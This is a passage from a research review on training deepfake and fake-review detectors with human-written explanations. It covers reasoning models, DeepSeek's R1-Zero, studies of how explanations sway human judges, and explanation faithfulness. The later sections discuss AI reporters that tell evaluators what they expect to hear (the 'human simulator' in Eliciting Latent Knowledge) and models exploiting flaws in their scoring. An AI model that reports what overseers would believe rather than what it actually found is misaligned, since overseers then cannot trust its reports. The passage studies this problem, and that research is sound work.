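Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, tested models on telling apart similar aircraft, flowers, cars and pets. Reasoning lowered the average accuracy of each of the five ordinary models by two to six percentage points. But all five got better at identifying pets, some by about ten points. Perhaps written descriptions of dog and cat breeds are more common or more useful than those of car models, but the researchers did not test this.

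They also compared fine-tuning a model on correct answers alone with fine-tuning it on answers plus reasoning written by GPT-4o. Training on answers alone worked better throughout. This resembles the comparison between label-only training and trace training, except that a machine wrote the traces and people perform well above chance on these pictures.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) offers an explanation it calls visual forgetting. As a model writes more, its next words depend more on the text so far and less on the picture. The researchers reduced the problem by training a model to keep basing its reasoning on the picture, so the problem isn't an unavoidable result of reasoning in words.

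*MVI-Bench* (2025) tested models on misleading images. The reasoning versions of openly available models did worse than the versions without reasoning, mainly on questions that depend on careful looking, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when they reasoned. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared 12 openly available models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 13.9 points when counting colours to a loss of 8.9 points when judging volume. A model can write down the steps of counting one by one, but judging volume may depend more on an overall impression.

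Reasoning does not override learned statistical patterns in general, though Liu and colleagues' grammar results might suggest that it does. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested this with word associations. Reasoning greatly reduced stereotyped associations in the GPT and Claude models tested, but not in Gemini or Llama, and it did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups in any model. Reasoning may have reduced stereotyped associations in the GPT and Claude models because their developers had trained them to avoid prejudice.

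All these experiments measure what happens when a model writes reasons before it answers. Except for Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning comparison, they provide little evidence about models that learn from reasons during training but don't write them before answering.

### What DeepSeek's experiment shows

The strongest claim that human reasoning limits exploration comes from DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that human examples prevent a model from exploring better, "non-human-like reasoning pathways". They call this a hypothesis and give it as their reason for training one model, R1-Zero, without fine-tuning it on any human examples of reasoning.

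R1-Zero received rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised its accuracy to 86.7%. During training, it wrote longer and longer solutions and began to check its own work and try alternatives, although nobody had shown it how.

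This proves that a model can learn to reason well without further human examples. To show that human examples would have held it back, the researchers would have to compare it with a similar model that had them. The closest they come is a second model, R1. They first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, and then trained it further on reasoning and other tasks:

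| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after human-like examples | R1 after reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

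The third column gives a fairer comparison with R1-Zero than the results from just after R1 was trained on the human-like examples, because R1-Zero had already been through reinforcement learning. In that column, R1 is still behind R1-Zero in mathematics and science but well ahead in programming. The final R1 overtook R1-Zero on AIME but not on CNMO or GPQA.

The human-like examples may have reduced R1's scores in mathematics and science, but other differences could be responsible. Guo and colleagues attribute the early drop to having too few examples, not to the examples being human-like. Training also rewarded R1 for sticking to one language, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward made the model slightly less accurate.

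R1-Zero also learned from human reasoning. According to the paper's appendix, its underlying model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. The model could therefore produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The appendix's more specific criticism of human answers is that they often leave out the checking and second thoughts that help a model.

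However, checking and second thoughts are not always signs of good reasoning. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared 15 small models with and without reasoning training. The trained models corrected themselves, considered alternatives and expressed doubt much more often. But expressing doubt was linked to lower accuracy, and considering alternatives had almost no link to accuracy. Correct answers were much more closely linked to how well a model's confidence matched the strength of its argument, which training barely improved. This link may be exaggerated, because the AI judge that labeled the traces had access to the correct answers.

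### From mathematics to perception

In mathematics, writing down an intermediate result makes the next step easier because the steps depend on one another. All the evidence in a picture is available at once, and Hopf and colleagues argue that detecting fakes does not benefit from intermediate results in the same way. They argue that the difficulty lies in finding the flaws.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning support this. When they rewarded a small model for identifying aircraft, flowers, cars and pets, its reasoning became shorter as its accuracy rose, whereas R1-Zero's became longer. They then rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning within a set range of lengths, and its accuracy fell as they raised the range. The longest range was only 60 to 80 characters, roughly a dozen words. The reasoning may simply have been poor, since the reward did not depend on its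 quality.

The models also start with different knowledge. DeepSeek's model had trained on many solved problems before reinforcement learning began. Nguyen and colleagues tested how well five audio language models could identify the speech features that their explanations mention, such as tone, speed and breathing. Even the best model answered only 49.4% of the test questions correctly, and rewards can't do much for a model that often misidentifies the features it describes.

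Another difference is that a guess between "real" and "fake" is right half the time, so rewards often strengthen bad reasons. But reinforcement learning also uses the wrong answers. In the earlier example, breathing was audible in 60 of 100 genuine clips and 50 of 100 fakes. Suppose that for each of these 110 clips, half of the model's attempts cite breathing and answer "human", while the other half give another reason and answer "fake". Each attempt that cites breathing then has an advantage of +1 on the 60 genuine clips and −1 on the 50 fakes. The average is about +0.09, so training slightly reinforces the use of this weak but useful cue. A filter for correct answers would discard the 50 failures.

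In this respect, training on outcome rewards suits unreliable cues better than training on filtered traces does. But it needs correct answers, and many examples to distinguish a weak cue from chance.

### A detector that learns its own explanations

Hopf and colleagues tried this approach on altered and generated faces. Their detector combines visual information from an existing fake-image detector, which they kept frozen, and from the image-processing part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model. The language part of Qwen receives both and classifies the picture as real or fake.

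The researchers first trained the model on labels to give a one-word answer, "yes" or "no". They then used reinforcement learning to make it describe the picture before answering. No person or other model supplied example descriptions. The reward for each attempt was

reward = format + 0.01 × (1 − |label − p|),

where the label is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine picture, and p is the probability that the model gives to "fake". The format part is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 if it does not.

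The factor of 0.01 makes the model learn the format first. Once every attempt in a group has the right format, the factor no longer matters. Suppose two attempts at a fake give it 0.9 and 0.5 probabilities of being fake. Their rewards differ by only 0.004, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this into advantages of +1 and −1.

The researchers trained on fakes made with 40 methods and tested on faces from a different source. These are the average AUCs, multiplied by 100:

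| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| The existing detector alone | 89.85 |
| Combined model, labels only | 93.32 |
| Labels, then more training on labels | 93.03 |
| Labels, then rewards, with the answer before the description | 93.23 |
| Labels, then rewards, with the description before the answer | 93.50 |
| Rewards without the label stage | 84.47 |

Nearly all the improvement came from combining the two sources of visual information. The second stage, learning to describe pictures, added 0.18 points, while results varied by about 0.4 points between runs. The model improved in five of six runs, but if the second stage made no difference, at least five would still show improvement about 11% of the time. Hopf and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive.

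The version that answered first could not use its descriptions to choose its answers, and it scored 0.27 points lower. That fits the idea that describing a picture first teaches the model something useful, but this difference is also smaller than the variation between runs.

These figures are for one-word answers, which the researchers prefer for detection. When the model wrote a description first, its AUC fell from 93.50 to 81.63. Its probabilities after a description were too extreme to rank pictures well, so the drop does not mean that its error rate rose by 12 points.

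The reward may have contributed to this. If the evidence suggests a 60% chance that a picture is fake, the expected value of the part in brackets is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. This is highest when p is 1, so the model gets the most reward on average by giving a probability of 100%. With a reward based on squared error, the average would be highest when p is 0.6.

The model described flaws much as a person would, mentioning unnaturally large eyes, glowing skin and blurred areas. People rated whether the described flaws were really there on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the model's descriptions an average of 3.57 and human-written ones 3.83. To check whether these flaws affected the model's answers, the researchers covered the regions it had named in 50 pictures. This increased the model's error by 45% more than covering comparable regions of the same faces.

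Even without any human explanations of fakes, the model still reasoned in human terms. Its language had come from human text, and the reward did not require new concepts. So removing the annotators' traces is not enough to produce the non-human reasoning that DeepSeek hopes for, at least in an experiment of this size.

Hopf and colleagues also tested whether the second stage made the model less dependent on traces of particular generators. They measured how much its internal representation changed with the generator, relative to how much it changed with the source of the pictures. This ratio fell from 0.525 to 0.479, as hoped, but it is an indirect measure of this dependence, and the small gain in AUC does not confirm that the model generalises better.

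### When nobody knows the correct answers

Outcome rewards are harder to use for detecting lies, because developers often can't check the labels. DeepSeek faced the same problem with tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable way to score answers. For those tasks, it used human-written examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, because longer training can teach a model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

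*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) proposes a way to train a model without human labels or known answers. The method searches for a set of answers that don't contradict each other and that the model can each predict from the others, then fine-tunes the model on them. This worked better than training on human labels in tasks where the model already knew more than people did, such as guessing a blogger's gender from their writing.

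The method could help where people judge poorly and the model has relevant knowledge that ordinary prompts don't bring out. But answers can be consistent and still be wrong. If a model has absorbed the belief that machines don't breathe, labeling every clip with breathing as human would be very consistent. The method also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, which makes it less promising for the latest cloned voices.

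### Limited reasons, unlimited answers

DeepSeek's claim that human examples cap performance is too strong if it refers to answers. A model that imitates people can outperform them by averaging out their independent errors, as the chess models did. Later training can also make up for a poor start. Reinforcement learning raised R1's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0% and brought HIR-SDD back to about the level of label-only training.

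The written reasons are more restricted. When Dvirniak and colleagues rewarded their model for correct answers, its reasons matched the listeners' about as closely as before. The study's list of 14 reasons does not include unusually clean silence or a faulty "s".

Even so, a model trained on that list can use such evidence. It predicts the answer from both the recording and its reasons, so the answer can depend on features of the recording that the reasons don't mention. Those features can also affect which reasons it gives. Suppose many fakes in the training data have unusually clean silence, and listeners described those fakes as monotone. The model could learn to write "monotone" whenever the silence is clean. Its answers would then be more accurate than a judgment based on monotony alone, but its explanation would name the wrong feature.

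Rewarding correct answers does not discourage this, because the model gets the same reward whichever feature it names. Developers who want a model to mention clean silence have to include it in the training explanations or reward the model for describing it correctly.

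## Do people judge better when they read the model's reasons?

Even if a model's reasons leave out some of what led to its answer, a reader can compare them with the recording or picture. This could help people who perform near chance, because they cannot check a verdict by judging the item themselves. Suppose a model is right 87% of the time, a moderator is right 54% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that the model is right rises to 89% when the moderator agrees with it and falls only to 85% when the moderator disagrees, so even then the model is more likely to be right than the moderator.

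### Finding a cue and knowing what it means

The moderator's task is easier when the model states a cue, because most people can hear whether a speaker stressed the wrong syllable or see whether a lamp post lacks a shadow. They then have to decide whether the cue shows that the item is fake. Everyday knowledge of light helps with the shadow, but the significance of many other cues depends on how often they occur in genuine and fake items, which the moderator doesn't know.

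*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) gives an example from Ott and colleagues' real and invented reviews of Chicago hotels. The paper's model treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Suppose half of all reviews are fake, and the word appears in 60% of fake reviews and 30% of genuine ones. A review containing it then has a 67% probability of being fake. If the word appears in 55% of genuine reviews instead, the probability is only 52%, but the reader sees the same highlighted word in both cases.

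The probability that a review is fake also depends on the overall share of fakes. If only one review in 20 is fake, even the stronger version of the cue raises that probability to about 10%.

Readers can catch some bad explanations by looking for the cue the model cites. One ForenX explanation put a car's steering wheel on the right, but anyone could see that it was on the left. Even then, the verdict may be correct, because the model may have based it on something else.

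*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If a model says that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, a person can follow the path and be certain. If it highlights words in a review that it calls fake, the highlights don't let a person verify that the review is fake. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In only five of them did people and AI together clearly do better than either alone, and in all five the explanation let people check the answer. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed this, so the list illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

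### Experiments with fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used the same hotel reviews to measure how explanations affect people's decisions. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Some saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words that most influenced the model's verdict but did not show whether each word counted toward genuine or fake. Others saw the most similar genuine and fake reviews from the training data.

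| What people saw with each review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (The model alone) | 87% |

Adding a heatmap to the model's verdict raised people's accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the verdict alone, but showing a heatmap without a verdict improved accuracy only slightly. This suggests that people used the heatmap mainly as a reason to trust the model.

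The published figures make it possible to check this. People who saw the verdict and heatmap followed 78.7% of the model's verdicts. If they followed a share a of its correct verdicts and a share b of its wrong ones, then

0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787 (verdicts followed)

0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725 (reviews judged correctly).

By this calculation, people accepted about 79% of the model's correct answers and 74% of its mistakes. Someone who followed 78.7% of the verdicts at random would have been right 71.2% of the time, so choosing which verdicts to follow improved people's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

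Lai and Tan also tested heatmaps that shaded random words. People followed 73.4% of the verdicts that came with these heatmaps, significantly more than when they saw verdicts alone. They followed even more with the real heatmaps, so which words were shaded had some effect.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses these results and finds that the accuracy statement helped people distinguish good advice from bad better than the heatmap did. But people interpret such statements poorly. In Lai and Tan's study, participants told that the model was only 50% accurate still trusted it more than those given no figure. Adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect.

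Lai and colleagues also tried teaching 480 participants about the cues beforehand. Some read guidelines taken from research, such as that genuine reviews contain more about the layout of rooms, while others practised on examples with highlighted words. Accuracy afterwards was about 60%. In a second experiment, another 480 people received the training, and most of them also had help while judging. Marking words in red for "fake" and green for "genuine" raised accuracy to about 70%, but highlighting them all in one colour made no significant difference. The red and green markings largely reveal the model's prediction, so participants may again have improved by following the model.

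In interviews, all 12 people who had trained on examples said they were confused about why certain words indicated a fake. They made up their own reasons to help them remember. If developers collected explanations from people trained this way, they would get a mixture of the model's cues and the trainees' guesses about why those cues indicate a fake.

### When the model is often wrong

When a model is right 87% of the time, an explanation that makes people follow it more often helps them. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested a harder case. They chose 20 reviews from the same collection so that the model misjudged eight and was only 60% accurate. They divided 178 people into four groups and gave everyone general advice on recognising fake reviews.

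People who saw the model's verdict and the words supporting it were no more accurate than people who saw only the verdict. They also didn't accept more of the model's mistakes, so explanations don't always increase trust.

Another group also saw a second model's opposite verdict and the words supporting it. These people accepted significantly fewer of the first model's mistakes, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They may also have rejected more of its correct answers. Showing one model's evidence for both answers worked less well than showing two models that disagreed.

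Written explanations can be about as persuasive when the AI is wrong as when it is right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people who first disagreed with an AI system switched to its answer. Among those with no previous experience of AI, 76.7% switched after reading a text explanation when the AI was right, and 73.3% when it was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a study where 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI system's help. Written explanations improved people's decisions by making them follow the system more, which helped because the system was right 75% of the time. The explanations did not help people recognise its mistakes. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. They followed the system more when the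 two assessments agreed, although it was no more accurate in those cases. People might be persuaded in the same way when a model lists several cues to explain its judgment about a possible deepfake, even if all the cues come from one mistaken impression.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a model too little. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues asked 373 people to judge ten statements about events such as car accidents and operations. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector. The researchers described the detector as either 54% or 89% accurate and set its verdicts to match that accuracy. Its confidence varied between statements, but its verdicts never included reasons.

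Participants' judgments had an AUC of 0.76 with the better detector, whose scores had an AUC of 0.90, so they would have done better by always accepting its output. With the worse detector, participants had an AUC of 0.57 and the detector 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had no group without a detector, so it doesn't show how much either one helped.

Participants moved further from the detector's score when the detector was more confident, especially when it predicted that someone was lying. The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to make an accusation as serious as lying and overestimate their own ability to spot lies. Participants who thought they could outperform the detector did deviate more from its score.

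However, the measure exaggerates the effect of confidence. Participants answered on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). Someone who always answers 10 is 15 points from the detector's low-confidence lie rating of −5, but 55 points from a high-confidence one of −45, so the distance grows with the detector's confidence even if the detector doesn't influence the person. The lower AUC is better evidence that people rejected useful advice.

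Reading the model's reasons might make people more willing to accept a correct accusation of lying, but Loconte, Monaro and colleagues did not test this. If the reasons were equally persuasive when the accusation was false, people would also accept more false accusations against honest people.

### Explanations that people like

Many evaluations ask people whether they like an explanation, which is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In a study by Lai and colleagues, participants preferred a tutorial that combined guidelines and examples, and about 90% called it useful, but those who took it were not significantly more accurate than people with no training.

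Similar ratings are common in research on deepfakes. *XPlainVerse* (2026) reports that raters preferred detailed machine-written explanations in 61.8% of comparisons and human-written ones in 30.0%, with the largest gap in ratings of specificity. In *LayLens* (2025), simplified explanations of why an image might be fake reduced users' mental effort and made them more confident. Neither these results nor Kuckreja and colleagues' preference study shows that explanations help people reject a detector's mistakes, and greater confidence is harmful if accuracy stays the same.

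*Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) did measure decisions, but it tested feedback instead of explanations. Its 110 participants judged videos with sound, then judged again with corrective feedback. On one collection, average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. Across both rounds, people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Telling people the right answers improved their accuracy only modestly, so a warning that only describes a suspicious cue may not help much.

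Warnings could also make people suspicious of everything. Müller and Choong compared their recent listening game with one from 2021. Accuracy on fake speech hardly changed (72.9% then and 71.2% now), but listeners called more genuine voices fake, so accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. A trial of warnings with explanations should therefore count how many genuine items people reject as well as how many fakes they catch.

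### Asking people before they see the verdict

People can help an AI system without reading its reasons. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a person and an AI system judge an item separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's verdict decides. The researchers simulated this method with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. On average, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide.

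When people first answered wrong and then saw correct advice from the AI, they adopted it only 34% of the time. In these cases, a second person who judged independently agreed with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person disagreed with the AI only 47% of the time, so items the AI gets wrong seem to be difficult for people too.

The method also did better than explained AI advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all of which involved Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. Berger and colleagues' formula shows why. If h is a person's accuracy, m is the machine's, and all errors are independent, the method's accuracy is

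hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the machine is right. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right. With h at 51% and m at 87%, the result is 69.5%, far below the machine's own accuracy, because the second person is almost guessing. With h at 78%, the result is 90.7%, better than a person or the machine alone. Human judgment is therefore most useful where people already have some skill.

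Everyday videos are one such case. In the experiment by Postiglione and colleagues, people were far more accurate than the average detector on videos filmed at home. The researchers also combined the ratings of people and detectors:

| Who judged | YouTube videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
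| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Adding detectors to the combined human ratings raised accuracy by about five percentage points on the YouTube videos but made no real difference on the home videos. In both collections, it removed all the most confident mistakes, defined as those where the estimated probability of a fake was more than 0.7 away from the truth. Without detectors, the combined human ratings made such mistakes on 1.9% of the YouTube videos and 1.0% of the home videos.

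In their confident mistakes, people mostly accepted fakes as genuine, while detectors tended to call genuine videos fake. People and detectors were never confidently wrong about the same video, but this is weak evidence that their errors complement each other. On the home videos, people made eight such mistakes and detectors made seven. With so few mistakes among nearly 800 videos, two independent groups would rarely fail on the same one by chance.

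### Would a model trained on human reasons make human mistakes?

A second opinion is less useful if it contains the same errors as the first. If two judges are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the items, and φ is the correlation between their errors, they are both wrong on

e₁e₂ + φ √(e₁(1 − e₁)) √(e₂(1 − e₂))

of the items. Suppose a person and a detector are each wrong 22% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on about 5% of the items. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 13%, and with a correlation of 1, it is the full 22%. A detector trained to reason like people could therefore keep its accuracy and still become less useful to them.

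Postiglione and colleagues' results suggest how this might happen. Detectors' accuracy depended more on low-level features such as colour balance than people's did. People did better when a face was easy to recognise. On the home videos, people did worse when the face's expression was exaggerated, while the combined detectors did better. Training a detector on human explanations might make it rely more on the features people use, including the misleading ones. HIR-SDD already describes some convincing synthetic voices as genuine, a mistake people also tend to make.

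But detectors can share people's weaknesses without such training. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2022 study of a listening game in which people and detectors tended to fail on similar types of synthetic speech. A model trained on human explanations can still use evidence that people miss.

None of the trace-training experiments described so far measures this correlation. Comparing HIR-SDD's errors with those of listeners and a label-only model, as proposed earlier, would measure it. If the trace-trained detector's errors were more similar to people's than the label-only model's were, its explanations would have to improve readers' decisions enough to make up for the loss of an independent opinion.

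Developers can avoid this trade-off by training the detector on labels and adding explanations afterwards, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues did. Readers should still record their own judgment before they see the explanation, or it may persuade them to repeat the detector's mistakes.

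## Do human-sounding reasons show why the model decided?

A detector can react to unusually clean silence but output the explanation "monotone", the word listeners used for similar fakes. A moderator who plays the clip may hear a flat voice and agree with the explanation.

This explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, and it describes the voice correctly. But it isn't faithful, because it doesn't describe what produced the model's answer. The difference matters when the moderator has to guess where the detector will fail. Based on the explanation, the moderator would expect the detector to catch a monotone fake with traffic in the background and miss a lively one recorded in perfect silence, but it would probably miss the first and catch the second.

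Different detectors may also need different explanations for the same verdict. In one fake clip that Staněk and colleagues examined, AASIST had reacted to an "s", CA-MHFA to an "e", and SLS to the end of a word and the silence after it. A listener's remark about the "s" would have faithfully explained only AASIST's verdict.

### What common scores reward

Most scoring methods would rate the explanation about monotone intonation highly. HIR-SDD's reasons, for example, score well if they match the ones listeners ticked. If a listener ticked only "monotone", a model that writes "monotone" gets full marks whatever drove its answer, while a model that correctly reports relying on the silence gets zero.

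Other scores compare the text with a human explanation. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore compares the meanings of the words. Kuckreja and colleagues criticise such scores for measuring similar language rather than whether a claim fits the picture. BLEU averaged only 0.39 in a sample of 500 explanations paired with paraphrases, although the meaning had barely changed (BERTScore gave 0.92). Sentences with opposite meanings can also score high, since "the pauses are silent" and "the pauses are not silent" share nearly all their words. Even so, the researchers used both scores to confirm that the explanations they had deliberately worsened were worse.

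Their own grading model also takes the picture as input, so it can mark down an explanation that mentions a sixth finger where there are five. But it doesn't examine the detector, so two detectors that give the same explanation for the same picture get the same grade, even if one chose its verdict at random. The grade measures how well an explanation fits the picture and what people would think of it, not its faithfulness to how the detector reached its verdict.

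### Changing the recording or the reasons

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes. They can remove the cue that the model named, in this example by using software to vary the narrator's pitch without changing the pauses. Suppose this lowers the detector's score from 0.90 to 0.86, while adding faint room noise to the pauses lowers it to 0.30. Any edit might disturb a detector a little, so the researchers also need a comparison, such as a small change in volume. If that lowers the score to 0.85, the drop to 0.86 is no evidence that intonation mattered, but the drop to 0.30 is still strong evidence that the detector relied on the silence in the pauses.

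Staněk and colleagues masked silence in much the same way, and Hopf and colleagues covered the parts of a face that their model had named. But the edit itself may look suspicious. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* that muting or cutting out part of a recording breaks up the sound wave and leaves digital traces. The detector may then react to the damage instead of the missing cue, just as AASIST may have reacted to smoothing.

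If the model writes its reasons before its verdict, researchers can also edit the reasoning trace while leaving the recording unchanged. They stop the model after it has written its reasons, replace "monotone" with "lively", and let it continue to a verdict. If it still answers "fake", its original reason probably had little effect on the verdict.

A changed verdict is harder to interpret. The silence may have led the model to write "monotone", which may then have led it to answer "fake". In that case the written reason affected the verdict, but the reader still doesn't learn about the silence. Researchers therefore need to edit both the recording and the trace.

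### Tying explanations to attribution maps

An attribution map shows which parts of a recording influenced a detector's score. If the map highlights the pauses but the written explanation describes intonation, the explanation is suspect. The map alone can't show whether the explanation is right, because it doesn't identify what in the highlighted part influenced the score. A pause, for example, might matter because it is silent or because a breath is missing.

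Li and colleagues used such maps to write explanations. They ran recordings in which only some passages are synthetic through three existing detectors. Three attribution methods (Integrated Gradients, LIME and Saliency) produced maps of times and frequencies, and a fourth, SHAP, ranked acoustic features using a separate small classifier. One AI model described the maps in words, and another used these descriptions and the recording to write the explanation. The researchers did not train either model for the task.

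Twenty people then rated 600 explanations, knowing that every recording was at least partly fake. For each clip they compared six explanations and chose the best. The researchers also checked how often the suspicious period named in an explanation lay entirely within a synthetic passage:

| Evidence given to the writing model | Specificity (out of 5) | Chosen as best | Period entirely within a synthetic passage |
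|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 1.90 | 7% | 4.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.45 | 14% | 48.2% |
| Saliency | 3.30 | 15% | 48.9% |
| LIME | 3.50 | 13% | 81.1% |
| All four methods, one detector | 3.55 | 21% | 49.2% |
| All methods, three detectors | 4.30 | 30% | 29.5% |

Attribution evidence clearly helped. Without it, the model tended to mark far too long a period as synthetic, and raters found little in the recording to support its explanations. Raters liked explanations based on three detectors best and found them the most specific. But these explanations located the synthetic speech less accurately than those based on one detector, so raters evidently favored detail without noticing that more of it was wrong.

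The location check compares an explanation with the recording. To compare it with a detector, Li and colleagues made the sound in the named region 1% louder, too small a change to cause obvious damage, and calculated

sensitivity = |change in the detector's score| / (duration × range of frequencies).

With all four methods and one detector, sensitivity was 22 times as high as with the recording alone. With LIME it was 327 times as high, partly because LIME selects very small regions. If a region of 0.1 seconds by 500 hertz changes the score as much as one of 2 seconds by 4,000 hertz, its sensitivity is 160 times as high. The location check also favours small regions, because a short period fits more easily inside a synthetic passage.

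These results show that the explanations point to places where the detector is sensitive, but not that the words describe what it responded to there. The researchers told the writing model to prioritize what it heard and use the maps only as supporting evidence, so its account could differ from the detector's reasons. They also kept only recordings that all the detectors classified correctly, whereas a moderator most needs a faithful explanation when the detector is wrong. In one test on genuine speech, the model cited "subtle, human vocal characteristics such as breathiness", the cue that misled many human listeners.

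### Predicting what a listener would say

Training on human explanations may itself encourage unfaithful ones. The argument comes from AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. If a thief plans to tamper with the camera, the system must account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but a person watching the video sees only a diamond.

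The developers therefore add a "reporter", which uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on people's answers. Christiano and colleagues write that this could produce either a direct translator, which puts the results of the system's calculations into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers except when people are fooled.

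For synthetic speech, suppose listeners label 100 clips and most of them make the same mistake on 30. Suppose also that the model has enough information to classify every clip correctly. What training favours depends on what the developer does with the 30 wrong labels:

| The 30 wrong labels | Labels matched by the translator | Labels matched by the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
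| Deleted | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Corrected | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Keeping the wrong labels in the training data favours the simulator. Deleting them, as developers do when they filter traces, leaves no data that distinguishes the simulator from the translator, so developers have to correct the labels to favour the translator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove formal versions of the first two results. If the people or programs that evaluate a model's answers make mistakes that the model can learn to predict, then every model that earns the highest possible reward is a simulator. Such mistakes include errors the evaluators share, but not purely random ones. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training based only on the model's behaviour may still produce a simulator. In one of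 the paper's examples, a model learns to check computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, the model could later approve faulty code because the engineer would have approved it.

Developers can avoid much of this problem for verdicts on synthetic speech by correcting the labels from their records, but they seldom have records that could correct the reasons listeners give. A database can show that a generator made a clip, but not whether the silence or the intonation gives it away, so the listeners' explanations are the only reference. A model trained to match those explanations does best by predicting what a listener would write, even if its own verdicts depend on something else.

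### Replies and possible tests

The argument shows only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because translating what the system has already worked out may be the most natural solution. They looked for a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible way it could fail. The proof by Friedl and colleagues also does not rule out training methods that examine a model's internal workings or favour honest solutions for some other reason.

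Burns and colleagues' experiments are somewhat encouraging, since their strong models did not copy all of their weak supervisors' mistakes. But those models were learning answers, which they could partly work out for themselves. A detector that learns to write "monotone" may have no tendency to write about silence instead, because people rarely mention silence when they describe recordings.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest training several reporters on different data, including a small amount of very carefully checked data, and investigating whenever any one reports tampering. A reporter that reports something no person would have noticed is unlikely to be simulating a person. This approach stops working if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another.

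Rewarding variety has a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could satisfy this by using the system's internal state like a random number to choose among stories that fit the video. So although HIR-SDD's traces varied more after its grounding stage, that alone is not evidence that they became more faithful.

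A more direct test would give the detector a known cause for its decisions. A developer could remove the background noise from the pauses of every fake in a training set, edit clips to confirm that the detector relies on this difference, and then train it on listeners' explanations. If it then writes about intonation and never mentions the pauses, it has learned to predict what listeners would say. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments like this, with models whose hidden knowledge researchers already know. None of the detector studies described so far includes one.

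### Reasons that people can inspect and correct

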